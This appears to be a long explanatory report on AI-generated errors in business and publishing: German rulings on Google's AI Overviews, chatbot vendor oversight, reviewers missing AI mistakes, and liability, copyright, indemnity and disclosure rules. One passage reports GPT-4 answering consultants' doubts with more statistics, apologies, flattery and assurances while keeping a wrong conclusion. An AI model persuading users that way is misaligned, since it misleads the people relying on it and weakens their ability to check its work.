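The publishers (the parent company and a subsidiary) sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied to the emailed copy that it could not process complaints at that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so the system could distinguish the two.

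Google argued that it only displays what other websites contain. Under German case law, a search engine is liable for that content only if it fails to act after somebody reports an obvious violation. The judges rejected Google's defence on 28 May 2026. They reasoned that the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, so it was Google's own content. Google could have compared the text with its sources without contacting anyone, and had not done so even after the complaint.

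Google also argued that users can open the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German publishers are responsible for a front-page statement if readers can understand it without turning to the story inside. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The judges were concerned that if Google were not liable, the publishers in the case would have had nobody to sue, because no website had made the claims.

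The court issued an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It rejected a few complaints, including one about a supposed partnership with a debt collector, because the publishers had not shown that the claim was false.

The ruling is not final. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information", and the company has since appealed. The Decoder, in *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, expects Google to rely on an early June decision by a Berlin court, which treated AI Overviews as a new format for search results. In that case, a perfume company objected to seeing its brand names next to cheaper imitations. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just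 a new search format* reports that the overview had apparently summarised other websites fairly accurately. The courts disagree about whose words an overview contains, but the Berlin judges did not have to decide who is liable for a false claim that appears in none of the sources.

A business that runs its own chatbot would find it harder to use Google's defence, because it chooses the documents and the replies appear on its own website under its name.

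### Who looks after the tool

Many businesses buy their chatbot from an agency or a software supplier. The business and its supplier then share the work of keeping the chatbot accurate, but each knows only part of what that requires.

| Task | What the supplier usually knows | What the client usually knows | Likely result if each leaves it to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the instructions | How the model responds to different wording | What staff are allowed to promise | The bot offers things the business doesn't do |
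| Updating the documents | Which copies the tool searches | When a policy changes | Replies repeat last year's terms |
| Reading the logs | What customers asked and what the bot replied | Which replies are false | False replies continue until a customer complains |

The instructions often begin as the supplier's general template, which has to suit a bank as well as a furniture shop. The template may include instructions to be helpful and solve the customer's problem. Only the client can add a rule against offering free collection, and the client may not know that the template exists.

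Documents go out of date because the person who changes a policy is rarely the person who manages the chatbot. If a manager at the furniture shop edits the returns page but the chatbot searches a copy that the supplier made in January, the website and chatbot will give different policies. Air Canada's website and chatbot also gave different policies, though the tribunal never learned who maintained the chatbot or whether a supplier was involved.

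The logs would contain the false replies, but the client often sees only a monthly summary from the supplier. These summaries commonly report the share of conversations that end without a member of staff stepping in. A false promise raises that share, because a customer who believes she will get a refund has no reason to keep asking. If the supplier's fee depends on that share, the supplier has little incentive to look for replies that were pleasing but wrong.

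Several organizations shared responsibility for New York's chatbot. The Department of Small Business Services worked on it with the company Nuvalence. It ran on Microsoft's cloud and was part of MyCity, a wider project under the city's technology office. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024) reports that the department's commissioner, Kevin Kim, knew about the Air Canada dispute and told a panel, "That can't happen to government". At the same event, Nuvalence's cofounder Rakesh Malhotra praised Kim's team for always asking "How do we get to yes?" and for not letting concerns slow the project down. A client and a supplier who both want to launch could easily each assume that the other had tested the answers.

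The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* concluded that the city had done a poor job of managing the MyCity project and overseeing its contracts. The city had spent $100 million on MyCity by then. The finding covers the whole programme, so it doesn't prove that weak oversight caused the chatbot's wrong answers.

A business that builds its own tool doesn't split the work with another company, but it can still split the work between departments. At Cursor, the engineers who could have recognised a login bug were not the ones answering the email.

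### How often deployed tools are wrong

There is no independent error rate for Air Canada's, New York's or Cursor's chatbot. The reporters in New York chose questions that were likely to cause trouble, which was a good way to test the tool's safety but gives little indication of how often ordinary users got wrong answers. Google gave no number for its "vast majority". Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a study that found regular errors in AI Overviews, including facts that the cited pages did not support, but summarizing web pages is a different task from explaining one company's rules.

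Complaints are a poor measure of how often a chatbot makes errors. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot answers 20,000 questions a month and 1% of its replies, or 200, contain a false promise. Some of these customers never act on the promise, others accept the refusal when they try to claim, and perhaps one in 40 complains in writing. The shop receives five complaints about 20,000 replies and may conclude that the chatbot is almost never wrong. If the shop instead checked 300 randomly chosen replies against its current policies, it would find about three false promises on average.

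Moffatt was unusually persistent in claiming a refund of several hundred dollars, which required a screenshot, a death certificate, months of emails and a tribunal application. It is unknown how many other passengers received the same reply and gave up.

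## Why reviewers miss the errors

Most of the faulty reports, filings and articles went through somebody who was supposed to check them, often under a rule that required it. Sullivan & Cromwell had a process for reviewing citations. Tobitt reports that the Danish newspaper Berlingske requires a journalist to process whatever an AI tool returns, and that its editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, told readers staff had clearly broken this rule in the article with invented experts.

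Review can also fail when people carry it out as required. In 2026 the *Sacramento Bee* used an AI tool to produce a new version of its own reporting on sexual assault allegations against a congressman. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, someone had reviewed the article, as the newspaper's owner, McClatchy, requires.

### CNET's audit of 77 articles

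CNET's 77 AI-written financial explainers from the winter of 2022–23 are an old case, but a rare one in which someone checked the whole set. MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected* quotes the site's editor-in-chief as saying that each was "reviewed and modified by a human editor". CNET still had to correct 41 of them, or 53%, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*.

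CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* reports that one of CNET's AI-written articles said $10,000 in a savings account paying 3% a year would earn $10,300 after a year. It would earn $300. An editor could have caught this without checking a source, but $10,300 is the correct balance at the end of the year, so the number probably looked familiar. Other articles contained phrases copied from elsewhere. CNET said that either the editor had not used its plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed them.

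The 53% includes trivial corrections. It shows how much editors let through, but not how much worse the AI drafts were than ordinary copy, because CNET did not audit a matching set of explainers that people wrote alone.

### Polished text hides small errors

Reviewers often judge a writer's care by the surface of the text, and look harder where they find spelling mistakes, clumsy sentences or half-finished references. A language model formats an invented reference as neatly as a real one, so the formatting gives reviewers no reason to look harder. The opinion editor of the Mississippi Free Press wrote that the column by a made-up author "didn't seem out of the ordinary".

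Experts can miss false details even in answers about their own work. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, to read a model's answers to questions about their own papers. Without prompting, all ten noticed that the model had misinterpreted something, but only one noticed false citation details, after spotting mistakes in their own name. When the researchers then gave them a checklist that covered citations, at least five found such errors. The answers came from an older open model, so the number of errors is weak evidence about current products. But the scientists had read for meaning, as a partner at a consulting firm would, and it is easy to miss a wrong journal or page number when reading that way.

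This also seems hard to fix by changing what reviewers see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that mattered. A redesigned display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. A firm therefore can't treat a reviewer's confidence as a sign that the review worked.

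### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

In 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and a team of academics tested what happens when skilled professionals use a tool that is wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 758 BCG consultants. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on writing prompts.

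About half of the consultants did a set of tasks that suited GPT-4, all part of developing a new shoe. Those who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better results. The other 373 had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without guidance. The spreadsheet they gave the consultants looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

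| Group | Consultants | Right recommendation | Average time | Coherence score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompt training | 125 | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The group without AI shows that most of these consultants could solve the problem. Everyone had the interview notes, so the consultants who got the answer wrong with GPT-4 could have used them to correct it. They also had a reason to try, because the firm considered performance in the experiment when deciding bonuses.

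The coherence scores help explain why a second reader might also miss the mistake. Other BCG consultants and business students graded how clear and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing the right answer. They gave higher scores to the AI-assisted work even when the recommendation was wrong. A partner who reviews a report for its argument is in much the same position as these graders.

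The experiment used a single task, chosen so that a model now more than three years old would fail it. Current models might well solve it, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the effect of today's tools. BCG also reports that people's efforts to improve the tool's output can backfire when the tool suits the task (BCG Henderson Institute), which complicates the case for human review.

### Deferring to the tool

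Psychologists call this pattern automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers first documented it before chatbots existed, in settings such as aviation. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

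Reviewers who check an answer by asking the chatbot to justify it may make matters worse. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study that logged 4,339 prompts from 72 BCG consultants using GPT-4 on a similar case about a clothing company's brands. When a consultant questioned an answer, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support it. When questioned further, it responded with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but usually reached the same conclusion. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds, and newer models may behave differently. But the study's advice to check facts outside the chat is sound for any model, because a second answer from the same chatbot is not independent evidence. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, the lawyers responded to doubts about ChatGPT's cases by submitting opinions that ChatGPT had also written.

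### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a consultant's report has 40 references, and a reviewer needs six minutes to find each source, locate the passage and compare it with the claim. Checking them all takes four hours. If the model cut drafting from five hours to two, drafting and checking together take six hours, an hour more than the consultant would have needed to write the report alone.

If the model also did two days of research, the firm saves a lot of time even after four hours of checking. But then nobody at the firm has read any of the sources, so the check matters more.

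A reviewer under pressure will probably check some of the references. Suppose two of the 40 are false, the reviewer picks references at random, and looking up a false one always exposes it.

| References checked | Time | Chance of finding neither false reference | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour | 56% | 94% |
| 20 | 2 hours | 24% | 76% |
| 30 | 3 hours | 6% | 44% |
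| 40 | 4 hours | 0% | 0% |

A reviewer who spends an hour diligently checking references is more likely than not to find nothing wrong, and may then reasonably, but mistakenly, conclude that they are sound.

In *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) gives the example of two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst looks far more productive on a timesheet, but whoever finds the two wrong figures later has to deal with them.

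Lijo also works out when checking is worth the time. Let q be the probability that a draft contains an error, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes it costs to deal with later if nobody finds it. In the first minute of checking, the reviewer finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The minute is worth spending if

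q > κ / (c − R)

If it takes 5 minutes to check a draft for an error, 10 to repair the error and 600 to sort out the consequences of missing it, a firm should check every draft from a tool that makes errors in more than about 0.85% of its drafts (5/590).

However, the reviewer seldom bears all the harm from a missed error. If the reviewer would lose only an hour, c is 60 and the threshold rises to 10%. A self-interested reviewer will then skip drafts that the firm would want checked.

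Reviewers may also stop checking too soon after finding no errors in, say, 20 drafts. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. Lijo calculates that establishing a rate below 0.85% takes 352 drafts on the same kind of task, all checked and all free of errors.

Quotas further reduce the time for checking. One editor at Nota had to produce 10 to 15 stories a day, which in an eight-hour shift leaves at most 48 minutes per story, including the writing.

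### When everyone expects someone else to check

Adding reviewers helps less than it should if each relies on the others. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of the false references in a draft and misses 20%. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would miss 4%. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 40%, together they miss 36%, which is worse than one careful reviewer.

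In an extreme case, neither the *Chicago Sun-Times* nor King Features effectively reviewed the invented summer reading list, although both have editors.

Consulting firms assure clients that people have checked the work. The head of the Management Consultancies Association told Raconteur that firms combine AI drafting with human expertise to ensure accuracy. Shaun Cremins, an independent consultant, told the same magazine that EY Canada's loyalty report appeared to have passed through "without meaningful verification". Cremins has no inside knowledge of EY's process, but the report's contradictory figures for the value of loyalty points support his view.

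### "Workslop" and the survey behind it

Some employees knowingly pass on poor AI drafts, leaving the recipient to check them. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab named such drafts "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025.

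According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of respondents had received workslop in the previous month, and they spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each incident. BetterUp estimates that this costs $186 a month per affected employee, which comes to about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people if 40% are affected.

BetterUp has a commercial interest in these figures, since it sells a platform for developing employees' skills and recommends it at the end of the page with the results. Collins (2025) also describes weaknesses in the method in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*. The survey asked people how much of the work they received was unhelpful or low in quality and, they believed, AI-generated, but they could not know for certain what a machine had written. It did not ask about bad work that people had produced unaided, or about good AI-assisted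 work, so it can't show that AI made things worse. Poor memos and slide decks were common long before AI, as Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) also notes.

The survey also counts only the poor work that recipients noticed, so it leaves out any errors they missed.

Its answers about sending workslop are more useful, because people have little reason to invent an embarrassing admission. A follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), reports that 53% admitted sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low in effort or low in quality at least some of the time. The main reason they gave was being stretched too thin, and 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions. Its authors, who include BetterUp's chief executive, blame management more than individual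 laziness. That conclusion suits a company that sells to managers, but it also fits the accounts of Nota's editor and of the freelancer who wrote the summer guide at night after a day job.

### Whether training and warnings help

General training in using AI seems to be weak protection against these errors. In the BCG experiment, consultants who received prompt training were right less often than those who had GPT-4 alone (60% against 70.6%). The difference could be chance (p = 0.08), but the training showed no sign of helping on this task. Its materials taught people to use the tool effectively, which may have made them trust it more. Sullivan & Cromwell's training did warn lawyers to verify everything, but the firm's emergency motion still contained invented material.

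Specific prompts do better. The checklist in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues directed scientists to details they had been skipping. Earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues, cited in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), found that interfaces that make people think before they accept an AI answer also reduce over-reliance. People rated those interfaces less favourably than ones that demanded little effort, which gives software companies a reason not to build them.

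Telling reviewers how often a tool errs might also help, if the number is right. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When Lijo told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it let none through. The experiment involved one model and no people, so it is only weak evidence about human reviewers, but it suggests that a firm that trusts a vendor's optimistic accuracy claim could miss more errors.

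### How often people get citations wrong without AI

Reviewers were missing unsupported citations long before language models. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 citations in medical writing with their sources. It estimates that 16.9% of the citations contained errors and that 8% contained serious ones, which usually means the source did not support the claim at all. A minor error might be a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

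The citations date from 1984 to 2022, so almost all predate ChatGPT. Most appeared in original research articles that had passed peer review, and the error rate did not fall over the period. It was somewhat lower in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal. That might reflect better editing or more careful authors.

This is the best available baseline, but it can't be compared directly with the AI cases. GPTZero judged that 14 of the 33 identifiable sources in KPMG's report (42%) did not support the text. However, it had chosen a report with obvious problems and used its own standard. Medical authors also write for readers who know the literature, while most people who write marketing reports do not. The baseline does mean that an unsupported citation is not in itself a sign of AI use.

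People also make mistakes in the details of references. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined computing education papers published since 2021 and found 225 references to real works with faulty author lists, usually because the writer had left out one or more names. References with invented details were much rarer but increasing. At the field's main conference, the researchers confirmed 3 in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one. Peer reviewers had missed them all. Zhao and colleagues found that most nonexistent references also get past moderators at preprint archives.

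Checkers also raise false alarms. The first version of an audit of 50 survey papers about AI reported that 17% of their references were fabricated. A second audit by the same project, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), used the papers' source files and found about 0.14%. The higher figure came from the way the first audit extracted and classified citations.

### What reviewers catch with time and sources

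Review works much better when somebody who knows the subject opens the sources. All ten scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues caught substantive errors in answers about their own papers. Chris Rudge recognised a false book title in Deloitte's Australian report because he knew the author's work. Opposing lawyers found the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion within days.

The Australian welfare department reviewed the report twice. The review before delivery produced only a list of formatting problems, while a footnote-by-footnote check after a journalist's questions found that some of the cited works did not exist. The second review was easier because the department had been told what to look for, but it required no new expertise. Officials needed only a reason to look up each reference and the time to do it.

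## Liability, ownership and disclosure

When reviewers miss an error, the client usually bears the loss first. Suppose the health ministry from the opening example paid $200,000 for its report on hospital staffing. A freelancer drafted part of it with a language model, and after publication a journalist found six invented citations. The ministry spent $20,000 to have the report rechecked and dropped one recommendation. It can claim against the consulting firm, the firm may claim against the freelancer, and the freelancer may claim against the company that supplied the tool, but each claim is usually weaker than the one before.

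### The client, the firm and the writer

A contract for professional advice normally requires reasonable skill and care, and in many countries the law adds that requirement if the contract leaves it out. A firm that cites sources without checking that they exist will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

The damages for the breach are harder to estimate. The ministry has a good claim to the $20,000 for the recheck, which it would not have needed if the firm had done its job. To recover the whole fee, it would have to show that the report was close to worthless, and the firm would answer that its staffing forecasts never relied on the six citations. Deloitte and the Australian government resolved their dispute without a lawsuit when Deloitte agreed to repay one instalment of its fee.

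A clause requiring the firm to ask before using a language model makes a breach easier to prove, because the ministry doesn't need to argue about the quality of the report. But the ministry may still recover little unless the contract also sets a consequence, such as a right to withhold the final payment.

Many writing contracts also include a warranty of originality, a promise that the work is the writer's own and infringes nobody's rights. The firm breaks this promise if the report contains copied paragraphs, even if it took care and didn't know about them. Invented citations don't clearly break it, because nobody else wrote them. It is unclear whether "original" covers text that a machine wrote without copying anyone, so a client who objects to machine-written text should say so in the contract.

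People who relied on the report without paying for it have a weaker claim, because they would have to sue for negligence and show that the firm owed them a duty of care. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no such duty to investors who bought shares after reading its accounts. A shop that planned its loyalty scheme around EY Canada's withdrawn report would probably face the same objection.

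Publishers and agencies often make freelancers promise to cover any losses from copied or false material, but they can recover only what the freelancer can pay. Nota's editor and the author of the summer reading list were hardly paid enough to cover a large claim. A firm also can't enforce rules it never sent, as Crikey found with its contributor. If an employee wrote the draft, the firm is generally liable for the employee's mistakes.

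The US Federal Trade Commission's 1984 policy on advertising requires a business to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. A chatbot's answer is unlikely to be enough, so a business that printed Gemini's figure for gouda consumption in an advertisement would have needed other evidence for it.

Publishing a model's errors can also lead to defamation claims. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen the warnings about errors and had not believed the answer. He never published it. A magazine that printed the same sentence would be the publisher of the accusation and could not rely on chatbot warnings that its readers never saw. Google lost a Munich case over AI Overviews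 because the court treated the false claims as Google's own content.

### Publishing copied text without knowing it

In most countries, a business infringes copyright if the text it publishes reproduces protected expression from someone else's work and no exception applies, even if it didn't mean to infringe. Ignorance mainly affects how much it owes. In the United States, a court that awards statutory damages (fixed sums that don't require proof of loss) must normally award at least $750 per work, but can award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect copying.

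Nota's chief executive told Poynter that the copied stories had each received perhaps three to nine views, probably from the company's own engineers. The copyright lawyer Chris Mammen replied that copyright protection is the same whether nobody or a million people see the copy. He thought the copied photographs were a much clearer case of infringement than the rewritten articles, where the answer depends on how much Nota took and how it used the material.

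Courts are still working out how far the supplier of the model shares the blame. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, in a case about nine German songs. According to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*, the court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both through "the memorisation in the language models" and through the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The judges held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics.

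The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision covers only the nine lyrics. But the regional court that issued it has since ruled against the music generator Suno over six compositions, again finding that the output infringed (The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026)).

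These rulings do not protect a business that publishes the output. If a greeting-card company asks a chatbot for a verse and prints the famous lyric it returns, the company has made its own copies, and GEMA could pursue it as well as the chatbot's supplier.

Near-copies are harder to judge, because copyright protects the way an author expresses facts and not the facts themselves. The European Union's highest court is considering a similar line in a case that Like Company, a Hungarian website owner, brought against Google. The case concerns the special right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their articles, not ordinary copyright. In November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that chatbots should be free to repeat the facts in a news story. In his view an answer infringes if it presents the story so similarly to the article that it can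 replace it, or if the chatbot got around a paywall or a block on bots. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) adds that paraphrasing alone does not make an answer lawful.

Invented details can make a summary less accurate but also less of a copy, as they did in this case. An article on Like Company's site reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary described a pool of 25 by 15 by 5 metres and critics of the plan, neither of which was in the article. Szpunar thought the summary probably did not infringe.

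Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he describes the case as the first time generative AI has come before the court, and reserves the right to refine his views on the wider questions. His test concerns online services such as Google's, so it would not directly decide a claim against a consulting firm. But it is a sensible way to assess Nota's stories, which kept the structure and information of the originals and left readers little reason to look for them.

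### Owning text that a machine wrote

The business may also be unable to stop others from copying the text it paid for. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) concludes that copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. These can include human writing that remains visible in the output or a person's creative arrangement of the output. With current technology, prompts alone do not give the user enough control for copyright protection, according to the passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship* (2025).

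Suppose a garden centre publishes 50 chatbot-written product descriptions unchanged, and a competitor copies them all. Under the Copyright Office's approach, the garden centre can keep using the descriptions but probably has no copyright claim over their wording. If an employee had rewritten 20 of them, the garden centre could claim copyright in the employee's additions. This may not matter to most clients who commission product pages, but it will matter to a publisher that wants to license an article or sell film rights.

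The leading American case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built a system called the Creativity Machine and applied to register a picture it made (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, without giving reasons.

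The Supreme Court's refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place, but the Court could still take up the question in a later case, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes. *Thaler* also settles only the easy case, because Thaler said that no person had contributed directly to the picture. People contribute to most professional writing, and courts have not yet decided how much rewriting is enough for copyright.

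Contracts with AI suppliers do not fill this gap. OpenAI's *Business terms* transfer to the customer all of the company's rights in the output, "if any", and Anthropic's terms contain the same two words. If nobody holds a copyright in the text, there is no copyright to transfer. A freelancer who promises to assign copyright in an article likewise can't do so for paragraphs that a machine wrote.

Britain has a different rule for now. Section 9(3) of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. For generative AI, this is usually the person who types the prompt, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. In the staffing example that would be the freelancer, so the firm and the ministry would each need a written transfer to own the text.

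This right may not last. A government report of March 2026 found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses it (SCL, *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*) and supported abolishing it (Simmons & Simmons, *A masterclass in can-kicking*). The report did not change the law. Abolition would bring Britain closer to the American position.

### What the suppliers' indemnities cover

Several AI suppliers offer an indemnity, which is a promise to pay if somebody brings an intellectual property claim against the customer over the output. Each indemnity has conditions.

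| Supplier | Who gets the cover | A condition that could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers of its API (programming interface) and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | The customer ignored or switched off citation or filtering features |
| Anthropic | Paying customers under its commercial terms | The claim arises from material the customer supplied |
| Google | Paying customers of listed services | The customer kept using the text after the rights holder complained |
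| Microsoft | Customers of Azure OpenAI and similar services | The customer can't show that it set up the required safeguards |

The table draws on OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Google's conditions come from Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, a collection of contract wording. Microsoft's safeguards include a standing instruction to the model to avoid infringing copyright.

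These indemnities do not cover everyone in the chain. OpenAI's definition of an Enterprise customer leaves out ChatGPT Business, the plan a small agency might buy. Anthropic's commercial terms do not apply to consumer accounts. If a consulting firm has a company account but its freelancer uses a personal one, the firm's indemnity does not cover the freelancer's draft. It also does not protect the ministry, which has no contract with the supplier and would need a separate promise from the firm.

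Cover also differs across the three ways copied text enters a draft. The case for cover is strongest when the model has memorised the passage, since the customer did nothing to bring it in, and weakest when the customer pasted in an article. Nota's editor put local newspapers' stories into his tools. A customer who did that with ChatGPT or Claude would probably lose the cover, because OpenAI excludes claims that stem from inputs the customer had no right to use, and Anthropic excludes claims that arise from any input.

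Fetched pages fall in between. OpenAI excludes output that comes from the content of a "Third Party Offering", but its service terms do not define the term, so a customer would need to check the main agreement to see whether web results count as one. Google Cloud's *Generative AI Indemnified Services* is clearer and lists grounding with Google Search, Google's form of retrieval, among the covered services.

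Editing can also weaken the protection. OpenAI's exclusions apply where the output "was modified, transformed, or used in combination with products or services" from elsewhere. This may mean only changes made with other companies' products, or any change at all. If it means any change, an editor who rewrites a paragraph puts the protection at risk, although the rewriting gives the business a copyright under American law. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower. It applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification, so a copied sentence that the editor left alone should stay protected.

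These promises apply only to claims that the output infringes somebody's intellectual property, so they would not cover a refund to a client, a judge's fine or a libel award that resulted from a false statement. Anthropic supplies its output "as is", does not promise that it is accurate, and requires customers to check factual statements independently. Apart from the indemnity, it limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and revenue. A firm that paid $6,000 a year for the tool and lost a $200,000 contract over invented citations could recover at most $6,000, and would first have to show that Anthropic had broken a promise.

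### Insurance

Firms that can't pass the loss to a supplier may turn to their insurer. The standard general liability policy for American businesses covers some claims over published words, including libel and copyright infringement in an advertisement. In January 2026 Verisk, whose policy wording many American insurers use, made new standard exclusions available. One removes cover for injury or damage arising out of generative AI. Another removes that cover only from the part of the policy that deals with libel, copied advertisements and similar wrongs.

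Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so a business has to check its own policy for them. A small shop could lose cover for a defamatory blog post because a chatbot drafted it.

Consultants and lawyers usually rely on professional liability insurance instead, because general policies tend to exclude claims over bad advice. Some insurers have prepared AI exclusions for professional policies too. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted one that applies to claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. It could exclude claims over a report even if a chatbot had only tidied the footnotes. A firm that doesn't know how much its employees use AI may also be unable to answer an insurer's questions accurately.

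### Rules on disclosure

Clients can manage these risks only if they know that the writer used a model. Stephens (2026), *Deloitte's AI Nightmare*, repeats a complaint that Deloitte charged premium fees without telling its clients that it had used one.

Australia deals with this mainly through its contracts with consultants. The government's AI plan for the public service, published in November 2025, makes outside providers responsible for the quality of their work whether or not they use AI. Its Digital Transformation Agency also offers model clauses that require a supplier to tell the department about any use of AI and get the department's approval. The clauses bind a consultant only if the department puts them in the contract. They alone wouldn't have prevented Deloitte's errors, since the department had already approved one AI tool and the false references came from other tools.

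Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

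Under a wide exception, a publisher does not have to disclose anything if a person has reviewed the text or it has gone through editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Most newspapers and consulting firms would say they meet both conditions. The rule therefore mainly affects sites and tools that publish text no one has read, such as a website that posts automated summaries of council meetings.

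The argument for exempting reviewed text from the European labelling rule is that readers have a responsible publisher to blame, which may be worth more to them than a label. However, reviewers miss many errors. Explainers like CNET's would probably need no label under the rule because editors had reviewed them, even though errors remained.

Labels can also give readers little information. Nota's sites carried the line "Powered by Nota News and Springwire.ai" at the bottom but did not explain how they used AI. Cleveland.com, a local news site in Ohio, credits some stories to an "Express Desk" and explains in the desk's biography that the desk uses AI and that staff review the results. In September 2026, one of these stories appeared under the name of a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had not seen it, according to Tobitt. The site blamed an error and corrected the byline.

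### The *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*

Newspapers disagree about whether to allow AI writing at all. The *Financial Times* bars generative AI from writing any part of an article unless an exception is approved. Its notice on Ricardo Hausmann's column in August 2026 followed from this rule.

Less than two weeks later, *The Wall Street Journal* defended a column by the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller, who had criticised the US Treasury's plan to buy back bonds. The detector Pangram rated the column 100% AI. Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI but denied that it had written the whole column, and said he had rejected some of its suggestions. He compared using AI to using a calculator. The *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, argued that what mattered was whether the piece made the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make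 it. He said nobody could doubt that this was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion".

Gigot's test suits a famous investor like Druckenmiller, because readers wanted to know what he thought of the plan. Politicians and executives have also long used ghostwriters. The test is harder to apply to contributors the editors don't know, because the text is most of what an editor can see of their thinking, and a model can supply the argument as well as the sentences.

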